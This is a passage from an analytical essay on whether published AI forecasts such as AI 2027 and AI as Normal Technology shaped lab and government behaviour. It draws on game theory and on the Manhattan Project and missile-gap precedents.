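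Lab leaders are the people least likely to have needed *AI 2027* to form their views. Amodei was already forecasting powerful AI within a few years before the scenario existed, and in 2017 Altman was warning of a Chinese AGI project. OhmyNews suspects a financial motive behind the calls for a slower pace, which it reads as a way for loss-making companies to gain time. It cites a draft prospectus that puts Anthropic's loss last year at about $8 billion, and notes that both companies released new products some ten days after their leaders endorsed a slower pace.

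Kokotajlo told the senators that the companies "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". His proposed test is whether the trend lines of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI bend downwards. Until they do, there is no slowdown large enough to make *AI 2027* wrong, so it is too early to call the forecast self-defeating.

### Whether anyone acted on *AI as Normal Technology*

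The same four conditions apply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The Trump administration's wish to spread American AI as widely as possible resembles their view and Ding's. But Nvidia and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were lobbying for looser export rules for obvious commercial reasons. Trump had also revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, three months before the essay came out. The policy also doesn't borrow the essay's proposals, which call for institutions that can absorb shocks. Sacks wants American companies to dominate the world market.

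China's planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Its plan for AI follows the pattern of a 2015 plan for the internet, so this way of thinking has domestic origins.

The essay describes reasons for caution that hospitals, insurers and other companies that might deploy AI already had, such as liability for mistakes. It is unclear whether any of them changed a plan after reading it. A purchasing memo that cited the essay would be better evidence of its influence than any resemblance between a company's plans and the essay's arguments. If the essay did make some companies more cautious, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption would have helped to fulfil itself, as critics suspect the race essays' forecasts did.

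### Races that only one side was running

A forecast can start a race only if beliefs about the other side matter. In a prisoner's dilemma they don't, because racing pays whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the contest over superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to race. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race by both sides at 1, and restraint while the rival races at 0 (the values are invented). If it gives the rival a chance $q$ of racing, it prefers restraint as long as

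$$3(1-q)>2(1-q)+q,$$

which is true when $q$ is below one half. An essay that moves $q$ from 10% to 30% changes nothing, but one that moves it from 40% to 60% starts a race, even if the rival had no intention of running.

Two episodes from the last century are the usual examples. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project eventually employed more than 100,000 people. Mark Walker found in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) that the German army had decided by early 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and its research stayed small. In late 1944 Allied investigators learned from captured papers that Germany had no bomb within reach. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost everyone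 else carried on. After the United States used its bombs against Japan, the Soviet Union began a crash programme, and a real race began.

In the late 1950s American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the gap favoured the United States, which had dozens of operational intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had about four. The United States continued its build-up anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

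People who draw on these cases argue that a government should check whether its rival is racing before it joins in, because fear of a race can outlast the evidence for one and can start a real one. Kuiken's reasoning is open to this criticism. In May 2025 he told an audience that he assumes China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so (The Washington Times, 2025). Someone who reasons this way can't be reassured, because they would expect to find nothing if China were hiding its progress. Kuiken did have some grounds for his assumption, since DeepSeek had surprised most Americans a few months earlier.

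Historians' work complicates both precedents. Einstein's letter easily meets the first three conditions, since Roosevelt knew its contents, acted on them and soon set up a committee. But the committee began with the $6,000 for Fermi's research that Aschenbrenner cites. Roosevelt did not back a large effort until October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible and small enough for an aircraft to carry. Their findings explain the Manhattan Project better than the letter, which reached Roosevelt two years earlier. Fear of Germany partly motivated the British work too, so the belief in a race mattered more than the letter that most famously expressed it.

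Desmond Ball (1980) argues in *Politics and Force Levels* that bargaining among the White House, the air force and Congress largely determined the size of Kennedy's missile programme. On that account, the false belief in a missile gap helped start the build-up, but domestic politics sustained it after officials knew the belief was false.

The two cases are also a biased sample, because people remember races that turned out to be imaginary. In 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic test would most probably come in 1953. It came in August 1949, so anyone who relied on that estimate would have been too relaxed. Racing an absent rival can also be reasonable at the time. In 1941, even a 10% chance of a German bomb justified a large effort, whatever captured papers showed later.

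On the present situation, the historian Niall Ferguson is closer to Aschenbrenner than to the sceptics. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and attributes both to the rapid development of AI. The race between companies is hard to attribute to an essay. Transformer reports that Aschenbrenner's fund manages over $1.5 billion, which is less than 1% of the hundreds of billions that American companies are investing in data centres.

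### Four possible verdicts

A grader who takes influence into account has four verdicts to choose from, and different parts of the race forecast deserve different ones.

| Verdict | Where it fits best so far | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| True because published | Possibly the official interest in a government AGI project, if one follows | Drafts or testimony showing that a decision-maker took the idea from an essay |
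| True anyway | Rivalry over chips and models; the race between companies | Plans from before June 2024; the same decisions in offices where nobody had read the essays |
| False because heeded | Nothing yet | A lasting slowdown, with minutes that cite the forecasts, at companies that had no incident of their own |
| False anyway | A Chinese sprint for AGI and a merger of the American labs, if neither happens in time | Records showing that officials never thought AGI was near, or gave up on cost or politics |

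"True anyway" has the strongest support, because the rivalry was under way years before either essay. The sprint and the merger are still open. If they don't happen, the race camp may claim that its warnings prevented them, and a version of the earlier formula shows how much to allow for that. Suppose a Chinese sprint had a 40% chance without the warnings and a 30% chance with them, and the warnings never provoked a sprint that China would otherwise have avoided. If no sprint happens, the chance that the warnings prevented one is

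$$\frac{0.40-0.30}{1-0.30}\approx14\%.$$

Some of the evidence already exists. Kuiken could say what he had read before he made his proposal, and the Commission's drafts would show when AGI first appeared in them. OpenAI's internal messages from late July 2026 would show whether anyone mentioned a forecast when the company decided to pause. It would also help to compare companies. If Google and Meta respond to their own incidents as OpenAI and Anthropic did, whatever their leaders think of *AI 2027*, then the incidents were probably enough to cause the response. Evidence about China will take longest to get. Walker could show what the German army had believed because its records became available after the war, but nobody outside the Chinese government can yet read the equivalent papers on AGI.
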